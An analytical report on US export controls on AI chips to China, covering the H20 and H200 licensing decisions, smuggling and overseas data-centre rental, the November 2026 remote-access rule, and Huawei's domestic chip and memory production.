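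Timing also weakened the early controls. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the bureau defended the short notice it had given the year before, arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts. But Nvidia lawfully sold chips with slower links for about a year before the 2023 rule took effect.

### Worldwide caps and the H20 order

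The 2023 rule extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, to make it harder for chips to reach China indirectly. It also covered companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. BIS clarified this part two and a half years later in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), evidently because it thought some sellers had missed it.

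In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule (Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025), which sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained under a presumption of denial. Every other country got an allowance of about 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equal to roughly 50,000 H100s, although data-centre operators that BIS had vetted could exceed it. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members, including France, were in the top tier. Poland was among those subject to a cap.

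The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. Industry and allied governments had protested against the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS formally rescinded most of the rule only in November 2026, and until then companies could not be sure which parts of the older guidance it had restated still applied.

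The administration tightened controls on sales to China while it was abandoning the worldwide caps. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20, and any chip that matched its memory or link bandwidth, needed a licence. This addressed the weakness in the TPP test, but through a letter about one company's product instead of a change to the published thresholds. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use.

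Three months later, the administration reversed itself and promised licences. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. The arrangement was legally awkward, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. It also brought in very little money because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. Nvidia's sales of the chip fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October.

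### The opening to the H200

On 8 December 2025, Donald Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell the H200 and the MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The H200's TPP is more than six times the H20's and the same as the H800's, but the H200 has full-speed links and faster memory than the H800. BIS wrote the decision into law in January with the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Chips qualify for case-by-case review if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives the MI325X a TPP of 20,800 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, so BIS seems to have set the limits to fit that chip.

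The policy has many conditions. The seller must certify that exports will not delay any order from an American customer or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for Americans. A laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers and prevent military use of the chips, and the seller must list the companies from China and several other countries that will use the chips over the internet. Cloud customers may pass on models trained on the chips only to parties named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees otherwise.

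The rules also limit volume. A product's total exports to China, measured in TPP, may not exceed half of what the manufacturer has shipped of the same product to customers in the United States since its launch. China can therefore get at most a third of the two countries' combined supply of any eligible chip. The condition also excludes chips designed only for China. The H800, for example, had no American sales, so its export limit would be zero. Nvidia can therefore no longer get this more lenient treatment by designing a special chip just under a threshold.

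The certification about factory capacity covers foundries, the plants that fabricate processors, but doesn't mention high-bandwidth memory, which has recently been in shorter supply. The promise not to delay American orders covers only the seller's own customers, so an H200 sold to China could still use memory that another American chip designer wanted.

Routing the chips through the United States also solved the legal problem with the fee. The policy covers only exports from the United States, and TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia must import the chips before it can send them to China. The day after BIS released its rule, Trump imposed a 25% tariff by proclamation (Mayer Brown, 2026), turning the share of sales he had announced into an import duty.

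BIS gave a different purpose than it had in 2022, saying the new conditions are meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". An administration could meet that standard with a very small lead. Some Republicans objected before the rule came out. In December 2025, Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a bill that would require the government to notify Congress of any sale to an adversary of a chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025).

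BIS's rule of November 2026 mainly concerns rented data centres and sales through third countries. None of the changes that Morrison Foerster lists withdraws the January policy. That leaves the following position for a sale to a civilian customer in China in December 2026:

| Chip | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Below the 2023 thresholds and slower than the H20 in memory and links | No licence needed on grounds of performance |
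| H20 | Licence needed since April 2025 |
| H200, MI325X and slower restricted chips that were on sale in the United States in January 2026 | Case-by-case review, with the January conditions |
| Faster chips, such as Nvidia's B200 (TPP about 36,000) | Presumption of denial |

### The argument over selling

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, campaigned for years to keep the Chinese market open. In April 2026 he called conceding it "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Huang had an obvious commercial interest, but David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, made a strategic case for selling China good American chips but not the best ones. Developers who write their software for Nvidia's chips find it expensive to switch. Each Nvidia chip sold in China may also deprive Huawei of an order, and with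 it some of the money and user feedback it needs to make a better chip.

Opponents of the sales think that China has too few chips, so each one it imports adds to its supply. Dario Amodei and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, have made similar arguments. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told Mast's committee in January 2026 that the H200 would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, as The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reports. At the same hearing, Mast said that if Nvidia's chips "were sold freely", China would probably overtake the United States, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026).

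The dispute over selling AI chips to China rests on a factual disagreement about whether an American chip replaces a Chinese one or adds to China's supply. If Huawei has spare capacity and too few orders, American sales weaken it. If Huawei can already sell every chip its suppliers can make, an imported H200 takes no sales from it and gives China more compute. Both could be true at different times. Imports add to China's compute during this year's shortage, while their effects on software habits and Huawei's research budget take several years to matter.

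### What happened after the approvals

On paper, BIS approved the sale to China of more than 879,000 of the 3.4 million AI chips that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell there, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, as AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports. If most of the approved chips were H200s, the total is around 17 times the three-year allowance that the AI Diffusion Rule would have given Poland.

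The committee pointed out that the Pentagon classes Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese military companies. The January rule bars "military end users" under BIS's own definition and does not refer to the Pentagon's list, so being on that list does not automatically bar a company. The safeguard therefore depends heavily on BIS's definition, under which a company the Pentagon classes as military can count as civilian.

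Licence approvals did not reliably lead to deliveries. The committee's records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). A Commerce Department official testified in February that China had received no H200s (Firstpost, *Shipments of Nvidia H200 AI chips to China remain stalled*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified that exports so far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026), including those to Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

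ByteDance and Tencent received their first Nvidia H200 chips in August, after Beijing began to grant import licences case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of the chips the United States allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland, and judges that domestic chips already dominated the market. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, reports that Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China at the end of August.

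Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced the figure on 17 November and said the company was no longer shipping the chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

The same Reuters article reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and that around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them in. The larger number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. An H200 costs about $25,000 to $30,000, so $2.4 billion would buy only 80,000 to 96,000 of them. Earlier quarters can't make up the difference, because Kessler still described exports to Hong Kong as tiny in July. Either Nvidia had not yet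 counted most of the stored chips as sold, or there were far fewer than reported.

The argument for dependence has worked out badly in practice. It relied on Chinese companies buying American chips if Washington allowed it. The companies seemed willing, since Nvidia and AMD sought licences for millions of chips, but Beijing could stop them from buying. Roy (2026) notes in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that by the day BIS issued the January rule, Sacks had already said China was "rejecting" the H200. American officials had also given Beijing a good reason to keep Chinese developers away from American technology by being open about the strategy. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that he wanted those developers to get "addicted" to it.

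Supporters of selling can reply that the United States undermined its own policy by banning the H20. Before April 2025, Chinese companies were buying billions of dollars' worth every quarter. When the chip returned a few months later, they bought almost none, and Beijing had just seen how suddenly Washington could cut off the supply. A steady policy might have kept more customers. But China was already a decade into its drive for self-reliance, and the large H20 sales did not stop it from building up Huawei. Dependence is also hard to use as leverage, because every threat to cut off supply gives the customer another reason to find a different supplier.

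The scarcity argument has held up better, though opponents overestimated how much the January decision would matter by itself. Chinese companies still struggle to meet growing demand for computing power, which suggests that Huawei is not short of orders and that imported chips mostly add to the total supply. Even the small deliveries are significant for the companies that got them. An H200 has the same TPP as an H800, so 10,000 H200s have about five times the processing capacity of the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3. Together, several clusters of that size are still a small fraction of what BIS approved.

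It is not yet clear from the record of Chinese models how much American chip sales help their developers. Since GPT-4, Chinese developers have taken longest to catch up with o3 and GPT-5, American models released in April and August 2025. They were working on competing models when H20 sales collapsed. Chip scarcity could explain the delay, but so could a few slow releases. Most of the H200s arrived between August and October 2026, too late to have helped much with any model released by December.

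If hundreds of thousands of H200s really are in Hong Kong, the January decision may not have had its largest effect yet. American rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so those chips have already passed American licensing. Beijing could admit them whenever it decides that the shortage of compute is a bigger problem than relying on Nvidia.

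## Smuggled chips and rented data centres

Few of the H200s that Washington approved have reached China, but Chinese developers have had other ways to use restricted American chips. Smugglers have moved chips into China through third countries, which breaks American law. Chinese companies have also rented chips in data centres abroad and used them over the internet. American export rules did not restrict this practice until 19 November 2026.

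### How the chips reached Chinese users

Before November, a company could ship Nvidia's best chips to Singapore or Malaysia without a licence, provided the buyer had no Chinese parent and the seller did not know the chips would go on to China. Smuggling could therefore begin with a legal sale. Other companies build Nvidia's chips into servers, which distributors and data-centre operators buy. If one of those buyers later sends the servers to China, the illegal step happens abroad, after the paperwork that American officials see. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that Nvidia follows the rules but can't control how its chips move through the supply chain, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

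Unlike smuggling, renting chips required no deception. In January 2009, BIS issued an opinion that supplying computing power through the cloud falls outside the export rules, and it confirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The chip stays where it is, so there is no shipment to license. BIS therefore required a licence to sell an advanced chip to a Chinese company's own data centre in Malaysia, but not to sell it to a Singaporean company that then rented it to the same Chinese company. Past rentals may still be disputed. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule contains "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres with Chinese customers.

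The case of Megaspeed International, based in Singapore, shows how hard it is to tell smuggling from renting. The company used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. American officials suspect that it also sent some of the chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. Purchase records don't show whether servers bought for Chinese tenants stayed in Malaysia, so someone has to go and count them. After the US government began investigating in 2024, Nvidia learned that Megaspeed did not want it to look at some of the chips in its data centres.

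The Commerce Department opened the investigation in 2024 but did not ask Nvidia for its sales records until May 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company's sites. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Singapore has separately investigated whether Megaspeed made false declarations about servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia.

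Huang's account changed within two days. On 1 December he told two House committees in writing that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". Hanson (2026) points out in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* that his Senate statement said only that he "did not believe" it was doing so. At the Senate hearing he acknowledged publicly for the first time that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". After years of denials from Nvidia, his admission largely settles whether smuggling happens, but it doesn't help much in estimating how many chips were involved.

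### Estimating the scale

The largest public estimate, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, is that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China despite the restrictions (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*). The firm compares shipments from chip and server makers with the data centres and installed chips it can find outside China. For years, the shipments have been much larger, and SemiAnalysis attributes the difference to smuggling.

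At 1,000 watts per chip, 1.5 gigawatts would run 1.5 million chips if none of the power went to cooling or the rest of the server. At 2,000 watts per chip, which is more realistic for the newest models in a working data centre, it would run 750,000. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended in October came to $2.4 billion, enough for at most 96,000 H200s. If SemiAnalysis is even roughly right, smugglers have supplied several times as many chips as licensed sellers have.

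Most of the firm's data is available only to paying subscribers, but the firm supports its case with public trade statistics. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country where the server was made, so a server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China is recorded as a Taiwanese export to Malaysia and a Chinese import from Taiwan. The gap is therefore good evidence that many Taiwanese servers reach China indirectly.

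It is weaker evidence of smuggling. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China, and honest traders use intermediaries too. Nanos and colleagues concede that some mismatch is normal and that the gap isn't all AI chips. Their better argument is that the units in the Indonesian and Malaysian trade are priced like AI servers. Their average value is $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, a level reached only in 2026. A server with eight of Nvidia's best chips costs about that much, while an ordinary server costs a small fraction of it. The average is also higher than for servers shipped to the United States, where AI companies are buying as many chips as they can get.

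The public figures account for only part of the estimate. SemiAnalysis finds at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that is about 220,000 chips, which would draw between 0.2 and 0.45 gigawatts. Chips smuggled in earlier years could make up some of the difference, as could other routes. SemiAnalysis thinks the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States, which the Southeast Asian figures would miss. Still, most of the 1.5 gigawatts rests on data that outsiders can't check, from a firm that sells it.

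Trade statistics also don't include the model of a chip, so an expensive server could contain H200s that Washington had licensed. They don't record who used a server after it crossed the border, so it may not have gone to an AI developer. They omit rented chips, which never entered China, and goods that smugglers declared as something else.

The Megaspeed case suggests how many chips a single buyer could handle. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. American officials suspect the company of diverting at least $7.5 billion worth of chips, according to *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026). At the same server price, that would buy about 150,000 chips. Nobody has proved that those chips went to China, but if a single company could divert that many, a national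 total several times larger is plausible.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) controls the sale of chips to data centres that rent them out, rather than treating the rental itself as an export. A seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre anywhere outside the United States that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

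A volume is significant if it exceeds 12 million TPP. An H100 or H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is about 757 of them. The 2,000 or so H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3 had a combined TPP of about 32 million, more than two and a half times the limit. The threshold covers serious training runs without affecting small customers.

Computing power in "linked" data centres is counted together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A Chinese company might avoid the combined count by renting 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites. This would work poorly for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but it could work well for serving users, because each site can answer questions on its own. The rule is therefore better suited to delaying new Chinese models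 than to limiting how widely Chinese companies can offer existing ones.

The requirement also applies after the original sale. If a data centre bought its chips for European customers and later rents them to a Chinese developer above the limit, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get one. Those that carry on without a licence "face future export restrictions". BIS can't easily switch off a chip in Johor, so it threatens to refuse the operator the next generation of chips.

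Sellers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt if monthly reports are filed (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). An American cloud company can therefore keep importing chips for its Malaysian data centre while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for a licence.

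The table shows how the rule would treat some typical cases.

| Case | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian company imports H200s for Malaysian customers | Yes, because of the destination |
| An American cloud company imports H200s to Malaysia for customers with no Chinese parent | No, subject to monthly reports |
| A Japanese data centre buys 500 H200s to rent to its only Chinese customer | No, 7.9 million TPP is below the limit |
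| A Japanese data centre buys 5,000 H200s to rent to a Chinese AI developer | Yes |
| The same data centre rents them to a Chinese online shop for product recommendations | No |
| A data centre in Texas rents 5,000 H200s to a Chinese AI developer | No |

The exemption for recommendations covers the systems that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. BIS reasons that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. That is probably true of the software, but it runs on the same hardware as frontier models, and ByteDance and Alibaba develop frontier models as well as recommending videos or products. A data-centre operator would have to monitor what its tenant was running to know whether the exemption still applied.

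The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have chips made abroad. BIS presumes that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless BIS has approved the designer or the manufacturer can show otherwise. A Chinese designer could try to get around the controls by setting up a company in Singapore and ordering chips from TSMC. The rule removes some of the ways fabricators and packaging companies could overcome the presumption when the designer or its parent company is based in certain countries, which now include the five newly listed ones.

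How much this restricts Chinese companies will depend on which licences BIS grants. It reviews applications for rented data centres case by case, whereas a direct sale of Nvidia's faster B200 to China faces a presumption of denial. BIS could therefore let a Chinese company rent a chip that the company would almost certainly not be allowed to buy. Commerce doesn't seem to have wanted the rule. In an unusual press release, BIS stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by TechSpot, takes this as a sign that Commerce had resisted "to the bitter end". Donald Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department now decides who gets a licence, may have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing.

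### Data centres inside the United States

The rule does not stop Chinese companies from renting chips located in the United States. Export controls apply when goods leave the country or change hands abroad, so they do not cover a chip that Nvidia delivers to Texas. Chinese companies may also build their own data centres in the United States and use them from China.

About 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips comes from data centres in the United States, according to estimates by the Center for Technology and Statecraft that Rogelberg reports. ByteDance accounts for most of that. The researchers expect it to be renting the equivalent of 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips by the end of 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000. At roughly 36,000 TPP per chip, the central figure is about 180 times the TPP that would require a licence abroad.

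These estimates also give a rough total for the chips China rents. If 60,000 chips are most of 13% of that total, China rents at least 460,000 of Nvidia's best chips, though the wide range for ByteDance makes that number very uncertain too. Rented chips could then matter about as much to Chinese developers as smuggled ones. They are also newer on average than anything Washington has approved for sale to China.

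SemiAnalysis expects Chinese spending on computing in American data centres to reach tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the figure for ByteDance, because 60,000 chips at about $50,000 each, including their share of a server, cost only $3 billion. Either the American route is much larger than 13%, or SemiAnalysis also counts buildings, power and commitments for later years.

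Chinese companies have a reason to rent data centres outside the United States, because American intelligence agencies can more easily watch those inside it, as the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out in May. That suggests a case for letting them rent in the United States, where Washington can see who is renting and could cut them off. Some of the rented chips may also have nothing to do with Chinese AI models. ByteDance still owns 19.9% of TikTok's American business, which needs computing power. But neither point changes what the chips can do. Huang told the senators that there is "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and physically having them.

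### First effects

The rule had visible effects within about two weeks, although much of the evidence is second-hand. Nanos and colleagues cite a report in the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia asked the companies that build its AI servers to stop shipping them to the four listed countries in Southeast Asia. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers in the region that servers they had already ordered won't arrive. Some operators that had signed up Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have frozen lending to such projects.

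Banks may turn out to be the more effective enforcers. A data centre takes years to pay off, and a lender now has to worry that its borrower will lose its main customer in February or be unable to buy new chips. Lenders' caution will also hurt operators who have done nothing wrong. In the five countries, everyone except the Americans now faces delays, including companies that have never had a Chinese customer.

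Their governments have grounds for complaint. Singapore is on the list even though it helped the United States inspect Megaspeed. The rule also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower status in the American control system, so a government could be penalised for not enforcing another country's law. Protests from allies helped to end the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025. The new rule singles out far fewer countries, which will make a joint protest harder to organise. Companies and governments can comment on the new rule until 19 January 2027.

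Industry's broader objection is that restrictions give business to Chinese suppliers, as Huang argued about sales to China. This objection is weaker in third countries for now, because Huawei has few chips to spare for export, but it would become stronger if Huawei began to sell abroad in large numbers.

Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote the Center for Technology and Statecraft's estimates, expects smugglers to adapt by moving to Japan, Taiwan and Europe, where sellers still don't need a licence for an ordinary customer. Requiring licences there too would mean treating close allies as smuggling risks.

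### Two bills and a chip that reports its location

Congress is considering a bill for each route. The Remote Access Security Act, introduced by Representative Michael Lawler, has passed the House and would extend export controls to remote access. A law would be harder to reverse than an interim rule, which a later administration could withdraw. It could also give BIS firmer authority over the use of chips inside the United States, since the agency would no longer have to wait for a shipment abroad.

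The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. It is one of several tougher Senate proposals, which ABC News reports include having the Commerce Department track AI chips to make sure nobody diverts them. The usual idea is location verification, in which a chip proves roughly where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key built into the hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal travels both ways. A chip in Shenzhen would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, about 2,600 kilometres away, however good its connection.

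A fast reply proves that a chip is nearby, but a slow reply may only mean that the network is congested, and a chip that is offline doesn't reply at all. Regulators would have to decide how many missed replies justify an inspection. The secret key also has to be safe from someone who has plenty of time to work on the chip in a workshop. Chips already in use might get the feature through a software update, but a smuggler has no reason to install it.

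Foreign customers may not trust a chip that reports to an American-controlled server, even if it reveals only a delay in milliseconds. They might reasonably wonder whether a later update could switch it off. That gives them a reason to look for other suppliers, which in turn gives chip designers a commercial reason to resist the requirement. Location verification could still be very useful in a case like Megaspeed's, where Nvidia would have learned within days that thousands of chips had stopped responding from Malaysia. But it can't replace controls on rental, because a chip in Malaysia would pass every test while a Chinese developer trained a model on it.

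Both parties want tighter controls. At the December hearing, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said of chips going to China that the "door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Hanson reports that some export-control proposals could pass in a defence package at the end of the year.

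## China's own chips and the limits on chipmaking equipment

Licensed, smuggled and rented chips mostly come from American designers, so Washington can try to cut off each source. It has less control over chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories make. How many of these China can produce depends mainly on its supply of lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the United States and its allies restrict sales of both to China.

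### Making advanced chips without EUV

A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive film. Chemicals wash away part of the film, and other machines etch the pattern into the material underneath. A factory repeats this for dozens of layers. The narrowest line that one exposure can print is roughly

k × wavelength / NA

where NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the machine can focus, and k can't go below 0.25 for dense lines. The best machines of the older kind use deep ultraviolet light (DUV) with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, so their limit is about 36 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Even with an aperture of only 0.33, an EUV machine can in theory print lines of 10 nanometres.

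EUV light is hard to make and handle. ASML's machines produce it by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second, then direct it with extremely smooth mirrors in a vacuum, because air and glass would absorb it. The German firm Zeiss makes the mirrors. A country that wants its own EUV machine therefore has to replicate the technology of ASML's suppliers as well as ASML's own.

SMIC gets finer lines out of DUV machines through multipatterning, which splits a dense pattern into sparser ones. In the simplest version, SMIC prints every second line, then shifts the pattern and prints the lines in between. That is enough for a 7-nanometre chip, whose finest lines are about 20 nanometres wide, since the names of chip generations no longer match any measurement. But each extra exposure has to line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres, and it takes machine time, so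 the factory produces fewer wafers. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million.

Extra steps also cause more defects, which matter most on large dies. If defects fall at random, the share of working dies (the yield) is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per unit area and A is the die's area. Epoch AI assumes, as an illustration, that 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processors work. The formula gives a yield of 18% for the 665-square-millimetre dies in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, and 35% for the 400-square-millimetre dies in its successor, the Ascend 950. A wafer of the smaller dies therefore provides about twice as much working silicon, which is probably why Huawei made the dies smaller.

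The formula exaggerates the loss, because Huawei can sell a die with a few faulty parts as a slower version of the chip. The 950 comes in many versions, with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) explains that only a fraction of the dies and memory stacks meet the target specification. Nvidia also sorts its processors by quality, but Huawei has to sort its memory too and pairs the weaker memory with the weaker processors.

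### Why memory became the tighter limit

For a while, Huawei could get around SMIC's limits. In 2024 it obtained about $500 million worth of 7-nanometre wafers from Taiwan's TSMC through another company, Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. A teardown of the 910C, China's leading AI chip of 2025, found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix.

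Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM in the months before the American controls of December 2024 took effect. A 910C uses eight 16-gigabyte stacks, so the stockpile was enough for at most 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026.

China had no replacement ready because, although SMIC could already make processors in volume, the memory maker CXMT was only starting on HBM, which requires stacking thin memory dies and connecting them through thousands of tiny copper-filled holes. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT used 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will use 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished AI chip, so a large part of this year's expansion won't increase output until next year.

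Huawei designed the Ascend 950 around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Processing a user's prompt takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte a chip fetches from memory. Generating the answer, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, depends more on memory speed. The 950PR version is meant for processing prompts and uses slower memory that China can make in quantity. The 950DT, which also generates answers well, uses HBM.

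### Huawei's chips against Nvidia's

An H100-equivalent is the arithmetic capacity of one Nvidia H100. The table uses Epoch AI's figures.

| Chip | First shipped | H100-equivalents | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | 0.76 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | 2026 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 1 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 2.5 | 8.0 |

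By this measure the 950 is weaker than the chip it replaces, because it contains 40% less processor silicon. However, it can work directly with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, which many models now use. At 4 bits, the B300 is still almost seven times as fast. The 950DT compares better with the B300 on memory. If it sells for about $20,000 and a B300 for $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, a buyer gets the same memory bandwidth per dollar from either. Huawei's chips are therefore more competitive for serving users than for training.

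Huawei also connects more chips into one system. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of them, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, and its next system will link up to 8,192. Every chip in Nvidia's rack can exchange data with every other at full speed, but distant chips in Huawei's larger system share connections that can become congested. Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to tell how much this matters.

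Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, and it breaks these figures down by where the chips' memory comes from. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million this year.

| Chip | Estimated units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
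| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

About a third of the chips, with about 40% of the computing power, depend on foreign memory that Huawei can no longer buy legally. The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate because Epoch AI derived them from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, and it calls them speculative.

Together, the 1.5 million chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million that Nvidia should produce in 2026. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, gives a lower estimate. It says that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei's output below half of Nvidia's, which implies a starting point below 0.5% of Nvidia's 2027 output. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's share is that low only when it excludes every chip without Chinese HBM. By either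 estimate, imports matter a great deal. If most of the 879,000 American chips that BIS had approved for China by May were H200s, they would match the computing power of Huawei's entire output for the year.

### Running models and training them

DeepSeek said on 1 December 2026 that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026) identifies the chip as the 950DT. TechNode reports the figures DeepSeek published for a two-hour period. The average request contained about 98,000 tokens, half the answers began within 277 milliseconds, and text then arrived at about 138 tokens a second, faster than anyone can read.

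That is good evidence that Huawei's chips can run a commercial AI service, but weaker evidence about their capacity. DeepSeek's system had already processed most of the input for earlier requests and could reuse the results, and speed for one user doesn't show how many users a chip can serve. When DeepSeek released V4 in April, it warned that throughput would be limited until the second half of the year, when it expected Huawei's 950 chips, according to the South China Morning Post.

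Training is harder to move to Huawei's chips, because thousands of them have to work together for weeks and a single faulty chip can hold up the rest. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes the difficulty to Chinese chip software that is "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable". Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for several years, though they can use domestic ones at extra cost.

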